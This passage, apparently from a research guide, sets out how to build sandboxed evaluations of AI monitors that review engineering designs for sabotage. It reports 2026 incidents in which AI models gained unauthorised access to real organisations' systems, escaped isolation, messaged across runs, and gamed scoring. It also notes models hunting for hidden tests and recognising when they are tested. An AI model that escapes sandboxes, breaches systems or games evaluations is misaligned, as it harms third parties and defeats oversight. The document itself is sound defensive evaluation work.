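A steady-state flowsheet describes a plant in normal operation, but much of the equipment that keeps people safe matters only when something goes wrong. Relief valves release excess pressure, control systems correct disturbances, and shutdown systems stop the plant when conditions become dangerous. Engineers include these systems in piping and instrumentation diagrams, which show the valves, sensors and control connections in detail. They also hold hazard reviews, in which a team works through the plant and asks what would happen if, for example, a flow stopped or a temperature rose too high.

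A model could therefore satisfy every requirement in a flowsheet brief without anyone considering whether the plant was safe. Liang and colleagues treated control design as a later stage, outside the preliminary design they were testing. Tian and colleagues' evaluation agent gave their workflow 84.3 for process safety, almost the same as the experts' 84.6. These ratings are weak evidence about safety, since a flowsheet contains little of the information a hazard review would need.

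A real plant differs from the simulation even in normal operation. Liang and colleagues' agent first analysed a simulated column whose trays were all 100% efficient. At 70% efficiency, a column that needed 13 ideal stages would need roughly 19 real trays. Heat exchangers also become dirty and feeds vary, so evaluators who want to know whether a design would work in practice should test it under several feed compositions and equipment efficiencies.

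Results should transfer fairly well to early design reviews, where engineers use the same simulators to compare flows, purities and energy use. They should not be used to judge how well a monitor would review relief, control or shutdown systems. Testing that would require different design files and specialist reviewers, and publishing the flaws would be much more sensitive.

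## Building the sandbox and the checker

In any of the five fields, mistakes in building the sandbox or checker can produce faulty designs or wrong verdicts that evaluators blame on the model.

Evaluators can use Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), instead of writing all of this infrastructure themselves. AISI's *Sandboxing* explains that Inspect handles the model's requests in one process and runs the model's commands in a separate sandbox. The sandbox is often a container, an isolated environment that shares the core of the host computer's operating system.

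### Open or licensed tools

The choice of engineering software comes first because it limits most later choices. Every candidate field has free, scriptable tools, such as OpenSeesPy, KiCad, Yosys, CadQuery and IDAES. Evaluators can install them in any number of sandboxes, and other researchers can rebuild the environment to repeat the test.

Licensed tools are closer to what many firms use, but they are awkward to isolate. Many contact a licence server over the network, so a sealed sandbox needs an exception for that connection. Others tie the licence to a particular machine and may not start in a new virtual machine. Some agreements also restrict automated use or the publication of benchmark results, so it is worth getting the vendor's written permission before designing any tasks. The need for commercial software is one reason Yu and colleagues left out about a third of EngDesign.

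The number of licences also limits how many runs can happen at once. Detecting a 10-point rise in silent failures from a 14% baseline takes about 476 runs across two conditions. If each run took five hours, the experiment would take 25 days with four licences and two and a half days with 40 copies of a free tool.

A reasonable compromise is to let the model design with free tools and use licensed software only in the checker, where one or two copies can process the stored files. If a licence lapses partway through, failures will begin at the same time across unrelated tasks.

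### Commands or screen control

Inspect includes tools for typing commands, running Python and operating a screen, according to AISI. Commands are the better default because their logs are easier to interpret. A command log might show that the model set a resistor to 390 Ω, while a screen recording shows a click and some typing that someone has to interpret. A misplaced click can also put a correct value in the wrong box, which adds errors that aren't sabotage. Evaluators who want screen control for realism can run some tasks both ways. If silent failures are much more common with screen control, the interface is probably causing many of them.

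The commands should come from the engineering tool itself, since GPT-5.4 routed boards far better through KiCad's engine than by editing the board file.

By default, Inspect may rerun a command that times out, up to twice. This is harmless for measurements, but rerunning a command that moves a hole by 5 mm could move it 10 mm, leaving an accidental flaw in the part. Evaluators can switch off retries for commands that change the design.

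### Fixed versions and a clean reset

A container starts from an image, which is a stored copy of an operating system and its software. Most people refer to an image by a tag, such as a Python version number, but the publisher can change which image the tag points to. AISI's solution is to specify the image's digest, a fingerprint that changes whenever the contents do. Evaluators should also use fixed versions of the model, the harness, the software libraries, the design rules and the material data.

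Suppose the honest runs are in March and the test runs are in April, and an update to the meshing program in between raises every calculated stress by 2%. Some borderline parts would then fail, which would look like sabotage. Regrading a few stored reference designs with each batch would expose the update, because their measurements would change too. Running the two conditions in random order also helps, since any update then affects both.

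Each run needs a fresh sandbox. Inspect creates one for every attempt at a task, while EvalScope's *Sandbox Execution* also describes a pool of long-lived sandboxes for simple coding benchmarks. A pool saves time with engineering programs that start slowly, but if one model loosens a design-rule file, the loosened file could still be there for the next model. The usual signs of leftover files are pass rates that depend on run order, or submissions that contain files from another task. Evaluators can test the reset by leaving a marker file in one run and searching for it in the next.

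Runs can also affect each other through a shared folder. AISI warns that an agent with write access to the host computer could change the configuration of later runs. Inspect blocks such access unless someone overrides the block.

### A checker that receives only files

When the model finishes, the evaluators stop the sandbox, copy one output folder to a separate machine and run the held-out checks there. *Sandboxing Agent Code* (2026) recommends using a single output folder and treating every file in it as untrusted until someone has scanned and validated it. This matters for engineering because many designs are programs. A CadQuery part, an OpenSeesPy frame or an IDAES flowsheet can do anything Python can. The safest method is to run the script in a throwaway sandbox that contains no tests, then send the checker only the resulting data, such as a STEP file or a list of members and loads.

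Models sometimes look for the tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a training run in which attempts to find hidden files or evaluation code became more frequent. If a designer can read the held-out checks, they become visible checks, and silent failures on those requirements will almost disappear. If the designer can change them, some designs will pass in the sandbox but fail when someone regrades them on a clean machine.

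Inspect keeps its scoring code outside the container, but that code can still run commands inside it. A scorer that uses the container's copy of KiCad relies on software and settings that the designer may have altered.

Large designs can cause a less obvious error, because Inspect's built-in sandboxes by default keep only the last 10 MB of a command's output and report no error when they discard the rest. If a frame analysis prints more than that, the first members in the list may be missing from the output the checker receives. A checker that counts violations would then pass an overloaded beam among them. AISI advises writing long output to a file and reading that instead, because Inspect does raise an error when a file is too large. A frame large enough to exceed the limit, with its first member overloaded, makes a good test case.

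### Logs and limits

A complete log contains the model's messages, every command and its output, any attempted network connections, and the exact software versions. It should also include a copy of the design after each change, so that evaluators can see when a flaw appeared and whether the model checked the design afterwards. Without these copies, they may not be able to tell a model's mistake from a repeated command or a failed save. The sandbox should send the log to another machine during the run so that the model can't edit it.

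SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* gives another reason to record the configuration. If someone finds a fault in the environment months later, the evaluators need to know which runs it affected, or they may have to discard every run.

Evaluators have to enforce time limits from outside the sandbox because a program can ignore its own timeout, as *Sandboxing Agent Code* points out. They should also limit memory, disk space and spending. A cap of $5 per run would keep the 476-run experiment below $2,400.

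Capable models can fail if the time and memory limits are too tight. Evaluators can check for this by rerunning about 20 pilot tasks with both limits doubled and seeing whether many more succeed. AISI also warns that running too many sandboxes at once can make a system unstable and cause evaluations to fail, so evaluators should check whether failures rise when more runs share a machine. A run that reaches a limit is an open failure, because the model never declared the design finished.

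### The 2026 incidents

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 stored runs, six of which involved such access. An outside company, Irregular, supplied the test environments. According to the prompt, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it on.

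The earliest incident happened in April, and neither company noticed the misconfiguration until the review in July. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the activity either. In the most serious case, a model obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Another of the three models stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Irregular confirmed in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that the internet access was unintentional.

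In OpenAI's incident, also in July, models worked around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Agents in supposedly separate runs also exchanged messages. In a sabotage evaluation, that would invalidate the sample-size calculations, because the runs would no longer be independent.

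The developers then changed how they run such tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that detects attempts to probe or leave a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its high-risk cyber tests to stronger isolation and asked outside evaluators to verify network settings before every evaluation and monitor runs live.

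OpenAI introduced more isolated sandboxes and tighter internet restrictions. It now monitors the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol in every evaluation where they use tools. It estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

AISI also had an incident, in a cyber test where it had deliberately given agents internet access. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists the responses: tighter internet controls, live monitoring and a reassessment of how AISI designs evaluations.

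### How far the incidents apply to design tools

Cyber tests are more dangerous than design tests. They ask models to break into systems, and the developers had reduced the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. Anthropic adds that such tests favour persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles. CyberScoop reports that Irregular also argues some of them need internet access to be realistic.

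A model can design a bracket or a floor beam without internet access or reduced safeguards, so evaluators can copy the datasheets, standards and parts catalogues into the sandbox and keep the model's normal safeguards. In a test that OpenAI created after its incident, the ordinary ChatGPT harness and system prompt reduced the tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100 in some comparisons.

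A network setting or a task can be wrong in any kind of evaluation. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the cyber test (22%), yet those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on their message board. An engineering brief can also be impossible by accident, for example if its weight limit is too low for the loads. OpenAI also found an agent cheating on a software task by copying the original package it was supposed to recreate. None of the disclosed incidents involved engineering design software, and the risk there is probably much lower, but the isolation tests take so little effort that there is little reason to skip them.

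### Testing isolation before any run

Evaluators using Inspect can easily leave internet access open by accident. Inspect's automatically generated container configuration disables the network, but if evaluators supply their own configuration, perhaps just to give a finite-element solver more memory, it replaces the generated one. The container software allows outbound internet access by default, so evaluators have to disable the network explicitly in their own configuration. That setting covers only the container, so a custom tool that runs in Inspect's main process can still reach the internet.

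The basic test is a script that runs inside the finished sandbox and tries to contact several outside addresses. Every attempt should fail. The same script should succeed on a connected machine, because a broken script would also fail to connect. A second script can confirm that the sandbox contains no passwords, held-out checks or files from other runs. Evaluators should repeat both tests before each batch, using the exact configuration of the real runs.

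For capable models, Anthropic also recommends having the model itself look for weaknesses, under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. AISI warns that a capable model may gain full administrative control of its container, so a virtual machine is safer than a container alone. Inspect's "local" option uses the evaluation's own file system, and AISI's *Sandboxes* says to use it only when the whole evaluation already runs inside another sandbox.

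People must also be able to stop the runs. *Securing AI testing environments*, guidance from the Australian government, recommends testing emergency shutdown procedures and warns against relying on prompts alone. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the three US agencies similarly recommend confirming that monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting agents after an incident.

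The prompt should still set limits. Anthropic advises phrasing them as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment, which may turn out to be false. In an agent test, the wording has to be identical in every condition, because different wording could explain a difference in the results.

If isolation fails without anyone noticing, models may look up published solutions. Scores on public tasks will then be unusually high, and the designs may share incidental details with the published ones, such as part names.

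### Validating the checker

Each brief needs at least one reference design that passes every check. Someone should produce that design inside the sandbox, with the same tools and limits as the model. This proves that the task is possible, which Anthropic recommends confirming before any evaluation.

One reference design isn't enough, because a checker can be fitted too closely to it. The 3.3 V supply in the circuit-board example works with resistors of 240 and 390 Ω, but 120 and 200 Ω give 3.33 V and are equally valid. A flange with its six holes turned by 30° is the same part in a different orientation, but a checker that compares hole coordinates would reject it. Ideally, two engineers who haven't seen the reference would each solve the brief, and the checker would accept both designs if they are sound.

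Seeded flaws test whether the checker accepts designs it should reject. Every requirement needs at least one design that misses it, and the checker should report that requirement as the reason for rejection. If a flange with the wrong bolt circle fails only because its file won't open, the test doesn't show whether the checker can detect a wrong bolt circle. Designs on either side of a limit are also useful. With a 240 Ω first resistor, a 430 Ω second resistor gives 3.49 V and should pass the 3.6 V limit, while 470 Ω gives 3.70 V and should fail. The checker must also reject an empty submission, the untouched starting file and a correct design for a different task.

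An engineer who did not write the checker should then grade a sample of designs without seeing the checker's verdicts. They should also try to find a sound design that the checker rejects and a faulty one that it accepts. This review is likely to find errors, since the CAD grader described earlier missed 17 silent failures until its makers tightened it.

The team has to settle each disagreement by correcting the brief, the checker or the engineer's verdict, and write down why. Anthropic's month-long review of its training environments shows why the written reason matters. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or opportunities to cheat. It also found that human reviewers had dismissed some warnings from its automated monitors as false positives, which left flawed environments in use for longer. After any change to the checker, evaluators should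 regrade every stored design, including those from earlier batches.

### Designs that models may already know

Public designs are convenient, but they may be in the models' training data. The evaluation will then overstate the capability of a designer that has memorized a solution. A monitor that has memorized the original, unflawed design can also find a seeded flaw by spotting what changed, without analyzing why the change matters.

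Changing the parameters of a public design makes the answer a model remembers wrong. If a public board has a 5 V supply, the new brief can ask for 3.3 V. But a model might still write down the 720 Ω resistor it remembers, and this honest error would look the same as sabotage. Evaluators should therefore measure how often models make honest errors on the changed tasks.

Evaluation builders also have to check that each changed brief can be met. The methanol column in the flowsheet example delivers 49 kmol/h of methanol from a feed that contains 50 kmol/h. If the feed drops to 30% methanol but the product target stays the same, no column can meet the brief.

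Comparing pass rates on the original and changed versions estimates how much memory helps. Detecting a drop from 60% to 40% takes roughly 95 runs of each version, before allowing for repeated tasks, and detecting a drop from 60% to 50% takes about 385. The two versions must be equally difficult, or the comparison will measure the difference in difficulty instead.

Unpublished designs are better, if a firm will supply them. The agreement with the firm should say who may see the files, whether evaluators can send them to a model's developer, and whether the developer may train on them. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that NIST, the US standards agency, runs a testbed that evaluates models on sequestered data.

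Publishing an evaluation can spoil it for later models. In the OpenAI incident, some agents read the cyber test's paper and public code and planned around the scoring rules in them. Evaluators can publish the briefs and a few examples but keep most of the seeded flaws and held-out checks private. They should read the licences of any open-source designs first, since some require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source on the same terms.

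### Acceptance checklist

The isolation, secrets, shutdown, reset and version tests need repeating before every batch. The others need repeating whenever the tasks, tools or checker change.

| Item | Accept the environment if |
|---|---|
| Licences | The terms allow automated runs, the planned number of copies and publication of the results |
| Isolation | Every outside connection fails from the sandbox, and the same script succeeds on a connected machine |
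| Secrets | The sandbox contains no passwords, held-out checks or files from other runs |
| Shutdown | A practice alert reaches a person, who can stop every run |
| Reset | A marker file from one run is missing from the next |
| Versions | Stored reference designs give the same measurements as before |
| Limits | Doubling the time and memory barely changes the pass rate |
| Logs | Someone outside the team can trace a chosen dimension from the brief to the final file |
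| Separation | The checker gives the same verdict on a clean machine with only the delivered files |
| Solvability | Someone has produced a passing design for every brief with the model's tools and limits |
| Alternatives | Different sound solutions to the same brief all pass |
| Seeded flaws | Every requirement has a flawed design that fails for the right reason |
| Empty work | Blank, unchanged and unrelated submissions all fail |
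| Outside review | An engineer who did not write the checker has marked a sample, and the team has settled every disagreement |
| Training data | Each task uses an unpublished design or changed parameters, with a new honest baseline |

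## Testing whether results carry over to real engineering work

An environment can meet every item on the acceptance checklist and still give results that don't carry over to a design office. For example, a monitor might work well on large project files but miss the kinds of flaws that a model would choose to insert. Evaluators therefore need to test each kind of transfer separately.

### From small designs to large ones

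*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) tested five language models as code reviewers on 100 samples with artificial bugs and 50 real bug fixes from open-source projects. The best model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had an F1 score of 0.847 on the artificial samples and 0.066 on the real ones.

It is hard to tell how much of that drop comes from size. The artificial samples had a median of five lines and the real ones 117, so nearly every large sample was also a real one. Kumar and colleagues also generated the answer key for the real samples automatically from the lines each fix changed, so a reviewer got no credit for finding a genuine problem elsewhere. *BugScope* (2025) reports F1 scores of 0.43 and 0.51 for two commercial tools on 33 real bugs, which suggests that such tools can find at least some real bugs.

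A better test would change only how much of the design the monitor sees. Evaluators can show the monitor a small flawed piece of a design and a version without the flaw, then show both again inside the block or building they belong to, and finally inside the whole project. The flaw and the requirement stay the same, so a fall in AUROC must come from the added surrounding material. *Debug Like a Human* (2026) gives a reason to expect a fall in chip code, because the amount of code in a whole processor makes it harder for a model to spot subtle bugs.

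Suppose the AUROC drops from 0.85 at one design size to 0.77 at another. With 50 sound and 50 flawed designs at each size, the margin of error on the difference is about ±0.12, so the drop could be due to chance. With 200 of each, the margin is about ±0.06, and reusing the same designs at every size should narrow it further.

### From one toolchain to another

How well models produce designs depends heavily on the tools they use. In the benchmark by Gao and colleagues, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ranked second of seven models when it typed commands, scoring 48.3 out of 100, but it scored only 2.0 when it had to use a graphical interface. On tasks that passed work between programs, models scored just 11% of what they scored on single-program tasks with the same software.

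Four of those tasks also had a version that let the model choose its own software. All 28 runs failed with the prescribed programs, while 13 of 28 succeeded when the model could choose. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) reports a similar dependence on the setup outside engineering, where the same harness raised one model's score to the top of a scale and left another's unchanged.

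None of these results concerns monitors. To test a monitor, evaluators can save each pilot design in two programs' formats, such as those of OpenSees and SAP2000, and compare the monitor's verdicts on each pair. If it catches 40 of 50 flaws in one format and 28 in the other, each score applies only to the toolchain used to get it. The checker should first confirm that both versions fail the same requirement, because conversion can damage a design. In one run that Gao and colleagues examined, a drawing lost its scale when another program imported it.

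### From seeded flaws to flaws a model would choose

For 42 of its chip designs, *RTLReviewBench* has both an artificial bug, made by one small automatic change, and a real bug left by a model that was trying to write correct code. The 12 reviewers missed 9 of 504 artificial bugs (1.8%) and 28 of 504 real ones (5.6%), possibly because an artificial bug changes a single visible symbol, while a real one sits in code that a model wrote to look right. They rejected the sound versions about equally often in both comparisons (21% and 22%). Testing with artificial bugs therefore gave about the same false alarm rate as testing with real ones, but only about a third of the miss rate.

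Even the real bugs were unintentional, and nobody appears to have measured how they compare with sabotage chosen by a model in engineering work. Evaluators can instruct a model to leave one requirement unmet, let it choose which, and compare how often the monitor misses these flaws with how often it misses seeded flaws in the same designs. Detecting a rise in the miss rate from 1.8% to 5.6% would take roughly 390 designs of each kind. With only 42, a typical monitor would miss about one artificial flaw and two real ones, too small a difference to draw a conclusion from. The comparison is also imperfect because a model following instructions may choose differently from one with its own motive.

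The seeded set should also cover many kinds of error, including omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. Seven of the errors were found by none of the reviewers, and all seven were omissions. The engineering equivalent is a requirement that the design never addresses, and a seeded set without any of these would probably make the monitor look better than it is.

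### From a lone monitor to a review process

In practice, engineers also review designs, so the monitor's value depends on how many flaws it catches that they miss. Suppose engineers miss 30% of flaws and the monitor misses 40%. If their misses are independent, 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of flaws get past both. If the monitor misses every flaw that the engineers miss, 30% get past both, the same as without the monitor.

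*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) compares human and AI reviews of the instruction files that developers write for coding agents. In 109 of the 139 cases (78%) where both had reviewed the same AI-written file, people raised a concern that the AI had missed. About a quarter of the human comments were about missing content, compared with 5% of the AI's, while the AI commented far more on formatting. This is good evidence that a monitor should not replace human reviewers. It provides less evidence of how often a monitor catches what people miss, which matters more to an office considering adding one.

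Combining several monitors may help. In Litvak's test, the best single system found 71 of the 100 errors and all the systems together found 93, though he did not count false alarms. Kumar and colleagues report that combining two reviewers made results worse. However, in their figures, each combination has lower recall than one of its members alone, which cannot happen if the combination keeps every finding.

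In a direct test, two groups of engineers would review the same designs for the same amount of time, but only one group would have the monitor's reports. The monitor fails if the engineers with the reports catch no more flaws than the other group, or if those engineers reject so many more sound designs that an engineering office would stop using the reports.

A test should give the monitor the same working conditions it would have in a real engineering office. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked AI-written drafts by looking up lines in company statements. The model caught none of the defective drafts when allowed no look-ups, 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine, on 25 drafts at each limit. It also looked up more lines when told that errors were more common. A monitor that expects half the designs to be flawed, as in a typical pilot, may therefore check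 more carefully than it would in an office where flaws are rare.

### From one field to another

Some flaws are visible only to readers who know the field's conventions. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI review on short Python functions, each with one planted bug. Some bugs broke rules from fields such as insurance, tax and aircraft maintenance. Detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and how much of the convention a reader could infer from the code. Each experiment used only five functions, so the percentages are coarse.

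Engineering has many such conventions. In the mechanical CAD study, for example, the brief for an L-shaped bracket was ambiguous. Rodrigues and colleagues point out that the standard practice is to give the overall length of each leg, but the engineer who marked the parts read the brief differently.

One way to test whether results transfer between fields is to rank the same monitors in both and compare the rankings. Four monitors would come out in exactly the same order by chance one time in 24, or about 4%. Six monitors form 15 pairs, and only 20 of the 720 possible orders reverse two or fewer of them, so chance alone would produce that much agreement 2.8% of the time. A result with more reversals would be only weak evidence that the ranking transfers. The monitors need to differ clearly in skill, because near-ties will swap places at random.

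Even within one field, model rankings can change between artificial and real samples. In Kumar and colleagues' results, four of the ten pairs of models swap order between the two, and Minimax M2.7 falls from second place to last, although the paper describes its rankings as stable. The real-sample scores are all close to zero, so some of these reversals are probably noise. Still, anyone using a sandbox ranking to choose a monitor should first check it on real files.

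### How models recognise tests

The result of an agent test also depends on whether the model suspects it is being tested. The case study from the UK's AI Security Institute distinguishes two causes of suspicion. Environment-driven awareness comes from unrealistic surroundings, such as implausible tool output, and task-driven awareness comes from the task itself, for instance because it is unusually sensitive.

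Souly and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. They used Petri, an open-source tool in which one model plays the user and simulates tool responses for the model under test. They built on Petri by adding a system prompt and tools that closely imitate Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

To isolate the effect of the environment, they recreated tasks from their institute's real Claude Code sessions inside this harness. They showed the three Claude models a real and a recreated transcript and asked which came from a test. The best model was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. So on ordinary tasks, the harness was close to real use. But on the sabotage scenarios, the models could tell the difference, often citing the high stakes.

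Some models also suggested, unprompted, that they might be in a test. Across the scenarios, the pre-release Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 never did, but the researchers could not read its reasoning. The case study does not give the number of transcripts behind these rates, so their precision is unclear. It found no confirmed sabotage, but the models could most easily recognise a test in the scenarios where sabotage was possible.

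Newer models may be more likely to detect that a test is simulated. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, September 2026) tests two improvements to Petri. In critique refinement, a copy of the tested model criticises each step of the simulation, the simulator revises it, and the copy picks the version it rates most realistic. DISH runs the tested model inside a real coding program, such as Claude Code, instead of an imitation of one.

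One evaluation measured how often the tested model judged a simulated transcript more realistic than a real one. A model that could not tell them apart would pick the simulated one 50% of the time.

| Model | Standard Petri, 149 scenarios | With critique refinement | Standard Petri, 24 coding scenarios | With DISH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
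| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

The 24 coding scenarios consist of 12 originals and 12 rephrasings. Only the DISH gains for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are statistically significant. Combining the techniques helped further on the coding scenarios, but every model still identified the real transcript most of the time. Ahlqvist and colleagues also recreated 50 real coding tasks, which removes the effect of the task. Neither technique alone reached 20% for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8, so the environment itself still revealed that it was a test.

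Making the tests more realistic also had a drawback. With critique refinement, the tests of GPT-5.5 drifted from their purpose, and their score for following instructions fell from 0.88 to 0.73. However, the more realistic tests revealed behaviour that the standard ones had missed. Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harm when it was part of routine work, but refused in the standard tests, where the harm was explicit.

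### Test awareness in design tasks

None of these studies used engineering design tasks, so what follows is inference. Real project files should reduce environment-driven awareness. Real engineering software should too, because no model has to make up the tools' responses.

The closest evidence comes from *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026), which began each test partway through a real coding session. A judge model compared the results with other real sessions and preferred the tests 42% of the time, compared with 43% for the untouched source sessions and 29% for scenarios built from scratch. The 42% and 43% figures rest on just ten source sessions. Across all 900 tests, the tested models voiced uncertainty five times about whether they were being tested. However, Lim and Neo were looking for models that overstep a user's instructions,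 and opportunities for sabotage may look more suspicious.

A safety-critical brief may increase task-driven awareness, since a model might be more likely to suspect a test when asked to design a hospital floor than a garden shed. This matters less if the model also receives such briefs in normal use. Souly and colleagues argue that the model would then be equally suspicious in real use, so the test would still represent its behaviour there. That argument seems stronger for engineering than for AI safety research, because engineers routinely design hospitals and medical devices.

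Evaluators can test both ideas by giving the model one engineering design in four conditions, which combine real or tidied project files with an ordinary or safety-critical purpose. The geometry, loads and requirements must stay the same. Evaluators would count how often the model mentions being tested, then ask it whether it thought it was in a test. Detecting a difference as large as 12.7% versus 26.5% takes about 126 runs per condition. If only the safety-critical purpose makes the model suspect a test, more realistic files won't fix that.

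### Exact checking or realism

The main argument for a narrow, exactly checkable domain is that evaluators know which verdicts are right. Even simulation can mislabel designs. *RTLReviewBench* began with 120 pairs of designs, but in six pairs the supposedly buggy version worked as well as the sound one. Those six pairs accounted for half of the bugs that reviewers appeared to miss.

Let e be the share of designs labelled flawed that are really sound, and d the share labelled sound that are really flawed. If the mislabelled designs are otherwise typical,

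measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (1 − e − d).

When e and d are both 10%, a monitor with a true AUROC of 0.90 has a measured AUROC of 0.82, and a perfect monitor has a measured AUROC of only 0.90. Evaluators can't correct for this error unless they know e and d.

A monitor could score well on everything a program can check and still be a poor reviewer of real engineering work. A program can verify the diameter of a hole, but it can't determine whether the brief omits a load or whether a note on a drawing is out of date. In the study of instruction files, people's advantage over AI reviewers was in judgements of this kind, about what was missing, untrue or out of date.

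Advocates of a realistic but loosely checked domain can point out that only real projects combine large files, harmless oddities and incomplete information. Any of these might cause a monitor that does well on clean examples to fail, and tests in a sandbox without them would never reveal that weakness.

However, a bad result is very hard to interpret when the answer key is imprecise. The F1 of 0.066 on real bug fixes could mean that the models are poor reviewers or that the automatically extracted answers are poor. Someone would have to mark the reviews by hand to find out.

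A test with exactly checkable answers is the better starting point, because adding realism to it is easier than fixing unreliable answers. Evaluators can place an exactly checked part inside a real project, as in the size test, and seed flaws only in that part. The surrounding files may contain errors that nobody has listed, so an engineer should examine a sample of the monitor's alarms there before counting them as false.

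### Why failure in an easy setting is informative

Reviewing designs in a sandbox with short files, written requirements and one flaw per design is easier in most respects than reviewing real projects. A monitor that fails in the sandbox will probably fail on real projects too, but one that succeeds there may still fail on them.

Suppose evaluators think a monitor has a 50% chance of being good enough for real work. A good monitor would pass the easy test 95% of the time, but an inadequate one would also pass 70% of the time. After a pass, the chance that the monitor is good enough rises only to

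0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.70) ≈ 58%.

After a failure, it falls to about 14%.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors of varying severity in astrophysics and machine-learning papers. The weakest reviewers, two open models tuned for machine-learning papers, found fewer than 5% of even the blatant errors, so there would be little point in testing them on harder material. The strongest systems found 57–73% of the subtle errors. That is a good reason to test them further, but it doesn't show how well they would find errors that nobody planted.

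This reasoning works only if the failure reflects the monitor's ability. In *RTLReviewBench*, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86% when the prompt told it to work through the code and give its reasons before its verdict. The financial reviewer caught a third of the errors with one look-up and all of them with nine. Before rejecting a monitor, evaluators should therefore check the labels on the designs it got wrong, then repeat the test, asking for reasons before verdicts and allowing more checks. They should also give it any datasheets or revision history that a reviewer would have on the job, since a sandbox without these is harder than real work in that respect.
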